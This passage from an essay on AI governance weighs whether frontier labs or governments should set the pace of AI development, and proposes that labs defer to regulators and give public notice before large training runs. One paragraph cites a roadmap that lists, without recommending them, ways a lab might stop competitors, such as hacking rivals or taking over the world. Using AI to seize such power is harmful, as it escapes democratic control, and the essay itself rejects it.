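The labs partly agree. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* accepts that democratic governments must set the rules, and that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI. But OpenAI sets its own pace until a government acts, so the principle doesn't yet require it to give anything up. *Radical Optionality* (2026) argues against leaving these decisions to the market, because markets handle the largest risks badly.

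Kokotajlo goes further, telling Lawfare that a company racing to superintelligence is attempting a "power grab" even if its AI is perfectly obedient, because its chief executive might then be able to control the government. On this view, a lab could succeed at every technical step in its plan and still do something terrible.

*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that any plan that needs Sam Altman's approval is suspect, and that the right plans are likely to be ones that the heads of AI companies would fiercely oppose. It also says that if OpenAI shut down, another company or country would take its place. So the labs and their critics agree that one company's restraint isn't enough, but the critics conclude that governments should stop all the labs.

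The objection is right about who should decide, but a lab can't avoid deciding in the meantime, because releasing the next model on schedule is as much a choice as delaying it. A lab that slows down also isn't overriding the government, even if the government opposes a slowdown, because no American law requires a company to train models as fast as it can.

A lab has much less right to impose its plan on others. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap lists, without recommending them, several ways a leading company might stop dangerous competitors, including sharing its safety methods, lobbying for rules that bar everyone else, hacking rival projects, and taking over the world. A lab can share its methods without anyone's permission, and it can lobby if it does so openly and accepts that others will suspect its motives. No private company should hack its rivals or seize power, however sure it is that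 they are reckless. It has more reason to distrust that judgment than any other it makes.

A lab's plan should therefore specify which decisions the lab would give up, and to whom. The lab could promise now that if Congress creates an agency with the power to stop a training run, it will obey the agency's orders even while contesting them in court. Until such an agency exists, the lab can give its evaluators and the public enough information to object before a decision takes effect. A modest start would be to give 30 days' notice before a very large training run, so that outsiders have time to ask why it can't wait.
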